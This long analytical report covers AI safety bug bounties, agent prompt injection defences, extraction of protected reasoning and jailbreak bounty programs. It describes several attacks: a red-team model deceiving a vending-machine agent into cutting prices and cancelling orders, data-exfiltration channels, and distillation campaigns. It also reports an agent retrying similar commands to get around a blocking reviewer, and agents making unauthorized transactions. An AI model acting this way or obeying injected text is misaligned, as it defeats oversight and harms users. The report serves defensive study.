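A blocked agent may also look for another way to do the same thing. Codex's Auto-review feature uses a second model that can block certain commands. OpenAI tested how agents reacted to a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, usually by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. The test involved no attacker, but an agent following an attacker's instructions would have the same chance to try again.

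### Asking the user first

Confirmation lets the user stop an action before it happens. A user who sees a resignation letter addressed to their chief executive will probably not approve it.

OpenAI measured how asking for confirmation affects ordinary mistakes in office tasks with confusing instructions and permissions. With a policy on when to ask, the share of relevant tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For Astra, it fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent.

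The policy did not reduce data leaks by Astra, which occurred in 4.3 percent of tests without it and 4.5 percent with it. Leaks may be harder to catch this way because they can happen during steps that seem too minor to need approval, such as opening a web page.

These tests don't show how well user confirmation works against an attacker. OpenAI gave the confirmation policy to the model as written instructions, so the model had to decide when to stop and ask. A successful prompt injection could affect that decision. The protection is stronger if ordinary software holds every outgoing email until the user approves it, whatever the model decides.

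Even then, the user has to notice the problem. Someone who approves 30 harmless requests a day may approve the 31st without reading it. An agent that asks about everything may also save the user little work.

### Limiting permissions and ways out

Developers can also limit what an agent can do, so that a successful hijack causes less damage. In Atlas's logged-out mode, for example, a hostile page can still mislead the agent but can't get it to open the user's mailbox. The drawback is that the agent also can't answer the user's email or check their bank balance.

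In one test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent in charge of prices and orders for a vending machine that Andon Labs had set up in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red fully succeeded in deceiving the agent, but it could not get the item for less than fifty cents, the lowest price the system allowed. Even if the agent still believed the lies, a rule against selling below cost would have prevented the first two losses, and a rule that customers can cancel only their own orders would have prevented the third.

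Limits on outward channels serve the same purpose for data. If an agent can message only the user's colleagues, an outside attacker can't simply have it email a contract to the attacker's own address. But it's hard to find every channel, and ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's limit on web addresses through one that was still open. A limit can also contain an ordinary programming mistake, like the one that let Check Point get around Lockdown Mode.

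### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Some designs go further and prevent outside text from choosing what the agent does next. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a meeting in their email and add it to their calendar. The work can be split as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: search the mailbox, extract a date, create a calendar entry.
2. A second model reads the emails but has no tools. It can return only a date.
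3. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a date and carries out the rest of the plan.

A hostile email with instructions to forward the user's bank statements now has little effect. The model that reads the email can't forward anything, and the software won't accept "forward the bank statements" as a date. The attacker can still supply a false date, so the user might miss the meeting.

This design gives a much firmer guarantee than training does, but it suits only tasks whose steps the agent can plan in advance. Someone who asks an agent to deal with a complaint, for example, wants the complaint to influence what the agent does. The more the agent's next step depends on what a stranger wrote, the less a developer can separate the two. Developers also have to write rules for each type of information, which takes work and makes the agent less flexible.

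### Whether limits can bound the harm

OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be solved is less alarming if developers can limit the harm anyway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that they can, and that they should do it by treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the system around it. Similarly, a bank doesn't need every customer to be honest, because its software blocks withdrawals that exceed what an account allows.

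This approach has an advantage over relying on success rates. If a system has no means of sending money, a prompt injection cannot make it do so, however many times the attacker tries. OpenAI conceded in its Atlas post that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees" difficult, but that difficulty applies more to the model's judgment than to the rules around it. The company's March 2026 comparison of an agent to a customer-service worker with capped refunds is closer to the researchers' position.

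The argument is strongest for agents with narrow jobs. A developer can write down nearly everything that an agent selling snacks from a vending machine should never do. Such rules are much harder to write for an assistant with access to someone's browser, email and bank. For example, a user who has just hired a lawyer may want to send a contract to an unfamiliar address. A rule against emailing unfamiliar addresses would block that message, but letting the model decide which ones to allow would bring back the original weakness.

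Limits can therefore cap the harm, but a general assistant may still be able to do a lot of it. The researchers propose using system-level rules alongside better-trained models. A model that resists nearly every attack can more safely be given some useful permissions, and strict limits on the most dangerous actions reduce the harm from attacks that still work.

### What a single report can fix

A bounty report about a general weakness can still lead to a specific repair, most clearly when it identifies a channel through which data can leave the product. Engineers can close that channel, which protects every user from attacks that rely on it, however they are worded. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent both led to such repairs, though the ZombieAgent report also showed that the first repair had been incomplete. Neither repair stopped ChatGPT from treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

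Reports can also supply training examples. A single email adds little to the huge number of examples GPT-Red can generate, and OpenAI says human testing cannot produce enough of them, or enough variety, for training. A report is more valuable if it reveals a new type of attack, because engineers can then generate thousands of variations and train the next model on them. They can also keep the original attack as a test for later models, as OpenAI already does with old jailbreaks.

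GPT-Red outperformed people, 84 percent to 13 percent, in attacks on GPT-5.1. This doesn't show that OpenAI can do without outsiders, because GPT-5.1 had not trained on GPT-Red's attacks. After a model has trained on them, the attacks that still work are disproportionately ones that GPT-Red doesn't find. Astra's weaker result against Gray Swan's human-written attacks fits this pattern. As OpenAI's own search improves, outside reports may become less useful on average, though unusual ones may become more useful.

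Automated attackers also work within scenarios their developers have built. OpenAI specifies in advance what GPT-Red can control, such as an email or part of a web page, and what counts as success. An outsider can look for attack routes missing from those scenarios, such as the hidden connection Check Point found between ChatGPT's code environment and the internet.

As models improve, fewer prompt injections will meet the program's 50 percent requirement, but some still will. Astra's 8.5 percent is an average over many scenarios, and an attack that fails in most of them may work almost every time in one, which is enough for a researcher to meet the requirement. If the researcher's report also identifies a missing limit, OpenAI can add it before training another model.

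## Account abuse, mass actions and hidden reasoning

A hijacked agent has an obvious victim, such as the user whose mailbox it searches. The other flaws on OpenAI's list mainly concern its own platform: ways to bypass its account controls, agents that misuse its website on a large scale, and outputs that reveal text the company keeps private. Some of these flaws harm users or other people, while others mostly threaten OpenAI's business.

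### What account controls do

OpenAI's category for account and platform integrity covers three kinds of control:

- Anti-automation controls check that a person, rather than a program, is opening an account or sending requests.
- Trust signals are facts about an account that suggest whether its owner is honest. A company might consider how old the account is or whether its payments have gone through, then give a trusted customer more access than a doubtful one.
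- Restrictions, suspensions and bans take away some or all of an account's access after its owner breaks the rules.

According to Quinn, the Bugcrowd rules also cover bugs that enable mass account creation and ways to break rate limits, which cap how much an account can do in a given time.

Most of these controls apply to one account at a time, so they work only if accounts are hard to get. If each account is limited to 100 requests a day, someone with 1,000 accounts can send 100,000, and banning one account reduces that total by only 100.

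When the controls fail, the most obvious results are fraud and spam. OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes comment spam apparently from the Philippines, deceptive employment schemes, and a likely scam from Cambodia that lured people with simple online tasks. Its 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes a romance scam whose operators used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging. People who lose money to such schemes may never have used an OpenAI product.

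Banning the people responsible helps only if they stay banned. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had offended again. When Anthropic banned one set of accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, and a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Bans also limit attacks on the models themselves. An attacker's chance of a successful prompt injection can rise sharply with the number of attempts. If OpenAI closed each account after five suspicious attempts, a person with 40 accounts would still get 200 tries.

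Strict enforcement can also harm honest customers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI sometimes bans a whole network of linked accounts together. An innocent account that looked connected to the others could be banned with them. OpenAI's phrase "manipulating account trust signals" seems broad enough to include a flaw that would directly harm a customer by letting someone else make them look like an abuser.

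### When an agent acts at scale

OpenAI will also pay for a report that one of its agents "performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale." It lists this item with the agentic risks, next to prompt injection, but it can happen without anyone hijacking the agent. For example, a user could deliberately have an agent open thousands of accounts on OpenAI's website.

Agents make automation harder to control because they use a website much as a person would. A customer may have a good reason to send an agent to OpenAI's website, such as changing a subscription. Instead of blocking its agents from the site altogether, OpenAI could stop them from opening accounts or require a person to complete the last step of signing up. A report of this kind can lead to a specific fix, which is what OpenAI wants from the program.

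The announcement gives no number for "at scale". One account opened by an agent presumably would not qualify, but a researcher who opened 10,000 to demonstrate the problem might break the rule against disrupting OpenAI's systems. It is probably safer for the researcher to open a few test accounts and explain why nothing would have stopped a thousand more.

OpenAI limited this item to its own website. An agent that opened thousands of accounts with an email provider could do as much damage, but a researcher would have to report it under the clause for other harmful actions and show that the harm was plausible and material. The announcement sets no such condition for actions on OpenAI's site, but the difference may be small in practice because the Bugcrowd rules require material harm in every case.

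### Why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. When asked to find a bug in a program, it might write out two explanations, rule out both, test a third and then reply in one sentence. The user sees that sentence and a summary of the reasoning, but OpenAI withholds the full text, which it calls protected reasoning. The bounty's second category covers outputs that return "proprietary information related to reasoning."

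The full text is valuable for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The answer alone shows the student only where the fault was. The reasoning also shows how the teacher looked for it, including what it tried and abandoned. With enough examples, the student learns to produce similar steps on new problems.

OpenAI tested how much difference this makes, in an experiment it published in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. It trained copies of one student model on an advanced model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received summaries of the reasoning and the other received the full text. OpenAI then gave both some light reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives these scores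 on two cybersecurity tests, with each student allowed to reason at the greatest length:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

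ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browser code. The teacher's examples came from defensive work, so the students had learned skills that an attacker could also use.

The student trained on the full text did not always do better. When the students had to reason briefly after reinforcement learning, the one trained on summaries like those OpenAI already shows its users scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6 percent for the other. Even when they reasoned at the greatest length, the student trained on summaries scored about three-quarters as high as the other on ExploitBench and about four-fifths as high on SEC-bench Pro.

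Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic about hiding the reasoning text. They argue that developers test their defenses too early, just after distillation, although a real copier would go on to train the student further. In their experiments, simple attacks using easily available data eventually improved a student's reasoning as much as attacks that obtained the full hidden text. OpenAI's results only partly agree. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between its two students on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8 points, but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

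### What a report on hidden reasoning involves

A researcher who gets ChatGPT to print what looks like hidden reasoning can't easily tell whether it is genuine, because a model asked how it reached an answer will readily write a plausible account after the fact. OpenAI can check by comparing the output with the model's actual reasoning if the report identifies the conversation.

OpenAI's rules also partly conflict. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to extract protected reasoning by circumventing safeguards. A public bounty solicits such testing, and under the 2024 security rules the bounty policy took precedence over other agreements. But those rules also required researchers who came across confidential OpenAI data to stop testing and delete it, as they would with a stranger's data. That fits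 poorly with the requirement that a flaw be consistently reproducible.

The researcher's account may also be at risk. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over coordinated extraction. A researcher's repeated attempts look much like that extraction. Making few attempts and reporting early would reduce the chance of a mistaken ban.

### The campaign of July 2026

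Six months after the bounty opened, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026), which describes an organized effort to extract protected reasoning from the company's models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text in a form they could read. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw about 16,000 requests that fit the pattern, from about 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

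Those figures show why account controls matter for protecting hidden reasoning. On the two busiest days, users sent an average of only four suspicious requests each. A per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked ordinary customers, so OpenAI had to recognize that thousands of accounts were acting together. Afterward it tightened its controls on new accounts, extended its network monitoring, and fixed the bug that had made the extraction possible.

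Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, Johnson writes. The category is meant to attract such reports, and this one shows that people other than copiers can find these flaws. But it came after the campaign had ended, and a bounty helps most when researchers find a flaw before copiers do.

OpenAI has since made extraction much harder. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from earlier questions in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses, but in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. An operator with enough accounts could still collect some reasoning, since a million attempts at a 0.9 percent success rate would yield 9,000 samples.

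OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". Anthropic had given more detail in an earlier accusation against Moonshot. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported over 3.4 million exchanges and said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

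The US government made a broader accusation on September 8, 2026. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA said that Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had together obtained billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In April, China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

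### A common technique

Distillation is also an ordinary way to build models, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) gives several examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller versions that it released, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI has offered customers tools for distilling its models. 新智元 calls unauthorized distillation a gray area that everyone in the industry tacitly understands.

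Neither OpenAI nor the agencies dispute that the technique is legitimate. In a February 2026 memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI acknowledged this but said it did not allow anyone to use its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models". The agencies objected to the misuse of accounts and to efforts to get around providers' controls.

So the disagreement is mostly about permission, and OpenAI decides what to permit. Its November policies forbid using its outputs to prepare training data, score answers or select examples for any model intended as a substitute for its own. A company that paid for every request and opened its accounts honestly would still break that rule, but it would be breaching a contract with a competitor, which is quite different from the fraud in the advisory.

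### Whose interests these categories serve

ITPro's heading for its account of the proprietary information category, "OpenAI targets IP protection", is fair. OpenAI says the program exists to prevent "tangible harm", yet it asks researchers to help protect material whose most obvious value is commercial. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made the commercial side of the April complaint explicit when he said that copying lets foreign companies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

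OpenAI argues that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to both defenders and criminals. OpenAI trains its own models to refuse criminals, but someone could copy the skill without the refusals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same argument, as does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

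OpenAI's experiment supports the first half of this argument, since the students acquired skills useful for attacks. It did not test the second half, which depends on what the copier does next. Moonshot could add safeguards, but Kimi is open source, so people who download it can retrain it to remove them. The risk is real, but before a leaked piece of reasoning could lead to an injury, someone would have to collect many such pieces, train a capable model and release it without lasting safeguards, and a user who means harm would have to get hold of it.

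Hiding the reasoning also hurts users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden text and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. O'Shei concedes that reasoning is not always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but says it is often the first sign of trouble. A user who could read it might catch a hijacked agent before it sent an email. Developers also face extra costs with the newest models. If an application edits an earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI discards the reasoning that followed, and the model has to work it out again.

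Hiding an agent's reasoning also has a safety argument, separate from concerns about competitors. Radware's researchers improved their ShadowLeak attack partly by reading the reasoning that ChatGPT's agent displayed, and OpenAI considers its private view of such reasoning an advantage over attackers. Showing the reasoning to everyone would help users supervise their agents, but it would also help attackers refine their injections. OpenAI could show more of it to customers it trusts, though that would give attackers more reason to target the trust signals.

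The case for the account category is much stronger. A scammer who returns after a ban can immediately resume defrauding people, and this harm doesn't depend on a rival first training a model. The same controls also protect OpenAI's revenue, for instance by limiting free accounts, but they are no less valuable to the people a scammer would target next. The case for actions at scale falls between the two. Thousands of fake accounts can be used for fraud, but an agent that floods OpenAI's website with junk requests may only cost the company money.

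The flaw that OpenAI fixed after the July campaign could also reveal other people's encrypted reasoning, according to 新智元. A model's reasoning about a medical question is likely to repeat the patient's symptoms, so a leak across accounts would violate users' privacy as well as expose trade secrets. OpenAI did not report that any customer's reasoning had leaked this way.

The last item in the category, flaws that expose "other OpenAI proprietary information", is the hardest to defend as a safety measure. It has no stated limit, so it could cover an exposed launch date, which would hurt only OpenAI. An exposed internal password could let an intruder reach customers' records, but that flaw would seem to belong in the security program.

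## Why jailbreaks are handled in private programs

OpenAI's public program can pay for a response that exposes the company's confidential information, but not for a jailbreak that gets ChatGPT to help with a biological weapon. In its March 2026 announcement, OpenAI put jailbreaks out of scope but said it periodically runs private campaigns on certain types of harm, which researchers can apply to join. It also excluded "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as responses that contain rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

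This leaves some serious jailbreaks that no program clearly covers. For example, someone might get ChatGPT to write convincing letters for defrauding pensioners. That is worse than rude language, but the private campaigns OpenAI named in the announcement concern biological risks. OpenAI could still reward the report under its case-by-case clause for flaws with discrete remedies. The researcher would have the best chance by showing a specific fault, such as a filter that OpenAI had forgotten to turn on in one of its apps.

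### The case for excluding jailbreaks

OpenAI did not explain in 2026 why it excluded jailbreaks, but part of its 2023 argument, that such problems have no direct fix, still applies. Jailbreaking was also among the most common exclusions in the AI vendor policies that Piao and colleagues studied.

One argument is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who typed it, so the company has no other customer to protect. This is convincing when the result is an insult that the user asked for, but much less so when the user can use the answer to hurt people.

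It may also be impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", meaning single methods that work across a whole set of forbidden questions. It aimed instead to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The following month, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had gotten information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88 percent.

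A defense can be worth improving even if it will never be perfect. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on a Claude model. The prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time without extra safeguards and 4.4 percent with them.

The number of reports is a more practical problem. Even in ordinary security bounties, many reports lead nowhere. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), which analyzes Google's internal data, found that most did not produce a product bug. Jailbreaking is easier to attempt than most security research, and its results are harder to judge. A reviewer has to decide whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate, whether it would help someone do harm, and whether that person could have found it in a library. Few people who review software flaws are qualified to do that.

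Finally, a report of a successful jailbreak may itself be dangerous, because it contains a working prompt and possibly the forbidden answer, and anyone who handles it could leak it. A company can reduce this danger by choosing the questions that researchers try to get the model to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first large jailbreak contest, which used questions about weapons whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves. In an open program, researchers would choose their own questions.

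### Why universal jailbreaks are different

These are all reasons to keep jailbreaks out of a public queue, but they don't justify leaving the worst ones unexamined. Sharma and colleagues argue that a universal jailbreak effectively turns a model into one without safeguards. They are most worried about people who lack the training to make a chemical or biological weapon on their own. To help such people substantially, a model has to give detailed answers for nearly every step of the work, and those answers have to be reliable because a novice can't tell a correct procedure from a wrong one.

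A jailbreak that works on only some questions leaves gaps. The researchers illustrate this with a process of N steps, each requiring help from the model. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs a detailed answer every time, the chance of getting through the whole process is

0.6ᴺ,

which is about 0.6 percent for ten steps. A universal jailbreak would raise it to nearly 100 percent.

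The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and independent, which isn't true of real laboratory work. An attacker might also find a missing step in a textbook, or combine several narrow jailbreaks. Still, the calculation explains why a company might offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak and nothing for most others.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced a series of private bounties for universal jailbreaks, all concerned with biological or related chemical risks:

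| Applications opened | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026, ongoing | Frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward | A predefined challenge | $50,000 |

The current reward is nearly seven times the $7,500 maximum that Quinn reported for the public program.

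The task has hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions "from a clean chat without prompting moderation." A clean chat has no earlier messages, so the researcher can't steer the conversation for an hour and then submit only the last line. Everything that makes the attack work has to be in the prompt, so the prompt would be dangerous if it spread, because other people could copy it. The moderation condition presumably means that the attack must not set off the systems OpenAI uses to detect forbidden content. If it did, OpenAI would have a chance to block the user before the damage was done.

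Requiring the same prompt to work on every question distinguishes a general weakness from luck. A prompt with an independent 80 percent chance of working on each question would work on all ten only 11 percent of the time. With five questions, as in the later GPT-5.5 round, that rises to 33 percent. The later challenge was therefore easier in this respect, although OpenAI may have chosen harder questions, and GPT-5.5 may have been harder to jailbreak.

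In 2025 OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has no such prize, though the company could still make smaller awards for partial success. Dropping the prize fits the concern with universal jailbreaks, but a patient attacker can get the same five answers with five prompts as with one.

Researchers need OpenAI's approval to take part. OpenAI invites people from a list of biology testers it already trusts and considers applications from others. For GPT-5, it wanted applicants with experience in security, chemical or biological risk, or red teaming (attacking a system to test it). They also had to submit a 150-word plan. By July 2026, OpenAI asked only for a name, an affiliation and a description of relevant experience, and had replaced fixed deadlines with rolling applications.

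Everyone who joins signs a nondisclosure agreement. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, it covered all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications, so researchers could not publish either successful or failed attacks.

OpenAI has not reported any results in its announcements of these bounties. When it doubled the reward in July 2026, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, how many people had tried or how long they had spent. The increase alone doesn't show the reason for it, since a company might raise a reward because nobody has claimed it, because too few skilled people have applied, or because a newer model could do more damage if someone broke it.

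### Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

Anthropic has published much more about its own contests. It already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models when it announced a new one in the summer of 2024. The new program, hosted by Bugcrowd's competitor HackerOne, gave participants access to safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

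The safeguards were "constitutional classifiers", which screen what a user asks and what Claude answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Sharma and colleagues, 800 people applied to attack the prototype and Anthropic invited 405, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

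An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer succeeded if it earned at least half as many points. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total because it also rewarded partial success.

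This was a strong result for the safeguards, with two large qualifications. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary users' traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it as a product. The highest-scoring attacks mostly exploited the grader instead of defeating the classifiers, so the grader probably overrated how useful some of the partial successes would be to a criminal.

One report seemed to succeed at first. The cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. This was an ordinary programming fault with a definite fix. Researchers who discovered a similar fault in ChatGPT would have a good argument for a reward under OpenAI's case-by-case clause, even if they found it through a jailbreak.

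### The open contest of February 2025

Anthropic next let the public try to jailbreak a Claude model protected by constitutional classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The test ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another entry borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. On the third day, the company had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

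The public succeeded after the selected experts had failed, but the two results are not directly comparable. The contests used different questions, and the public version probably refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype, which left attackers more room. The result of an open contest can also depend heavily on when the company ends it. If Anthropic had closed this one after five days, it would have reported no successes.

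Anthropic pointed out that the contest was also easier than a real attack. Participants learned almost immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and update the classifiers in response.

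### Later rounds and the current program

In 2025 Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty on classifiers it had not yet released. It then developed a version that needs less computing power and judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of real use, so this time the robustness did not depend on refusing nearly half of what users asked.

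Participants again faced a fixed set of questions, this time eight, and an answer still had to score at least half as high as an unguarded model's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) excludes from its total the queries of anyone whom the classifiers blocked 5 percent of the time or less. Some people may have joined mainly for free access to Claude, and counting their ordinary questions as attacks would have made the system look stronger than it was.

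Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is now permanent and offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants receive the questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version. Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. This second test is useful because a working jailbreak that the company detects within an hour is less dangerous than one that nobody notices.

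Anthropic's confidentiality rules are about as strict as OpenAI's. Participants may disclose that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may publish anything participants submit. Unlike OpenAI so far, it has used this freedom to release figures, including unflattering ones.

### Jailbreaks for cyberattacks

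None of the OpenAI bounties above covers cyberattacks. Anthropic tested its safeguards against this kind of misuse before it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one during brief testing.

People soon claimed publicly to have broken the model. SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have gotten useful information from it on cybersecurity, chemistry and other sensitive topics. Such a claim may show that the model produced some forbidden text, but not whether the method works on other questions or whether the text would help an attacker who already has a search engine. A private bounty uses fixed questions and graded answers, which are meant to settle both points.

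In a less public case, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

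Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon method bypassed only the blocks within that margin. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with other available models is a sensible way to judge the danger. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more legitimate programming work.

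The episode revealed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with its partners, running from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different attacks it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
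- how easily someone else could obtain the method.

Anthropic rates a jailbreak 0 if it adds nothing to existing tools, regardless of other factors. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. OpenAI applies a cruder version of this test by excluding answers that are easy to find with a search engine.

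Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, even if they aren't universal. It did not mention a reward in either post about the program. The program shows that a company can accept individual jailbreaks and sort them by severity, at least in a field where reviewers can compare the result with existing tools. OpenAI could do something similar for serious jailbreaks that its biology bounty doesn't cover, but it would need people able to judge the answers and probably a confidential channel separate from the public queue.

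### What it means when nobody wins

If participants in a private bounty fail to break a system, that is some evidence that the system is secure, because the company knows who took part, which questions they faced and roughly how long they worked. The Safety Bug Bounty is public, so OpenAI can't know how many people tested an agent, found nothing and never filed a report. A month without reports therefore proves very little. A public program is better at finding flaws that nobody thought to ask about, and one valid report is enough to prove that such a flaw exists.

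How much a private bounty proves depends on its size. The open contest of 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in h hours is

e^(−h/3,700).

Applied to Anthropic's other tests, this gives:

| Test | Approximate hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Chance of finding none at the open contest's rate |
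|---|---|---|---|
| First private bounty | 4,720 | 0 | 28% |
| Next-generation classifiers | 1,700 | 0 | 63% |
| Fable 5 cyber safeguards | 1,000 | 0 | 76% |

A safeguard no stronger than the one the public broke would therefore survive a 1,000-hour bounty about three times in four. That chance would fall to 5 percent at roughly 11,000 hours. These figures are rough because the rate comes from a single success and experts get more done in an hour than beginners. Other evidence Anthropic reports suggests that the newer systems are stronger, but the lack of a winner is weak evidence of this.

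People may also keep a jailbreak to themselves. A criminal has no reason to claim the prize, and a researcher who wants to publish may refuse to sign the agreement. Those who do sign have little reason to go beyond what the rules reward. In Anthropic's first bounty, participants were paid once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a larger incentive might have led to stronger attacks.

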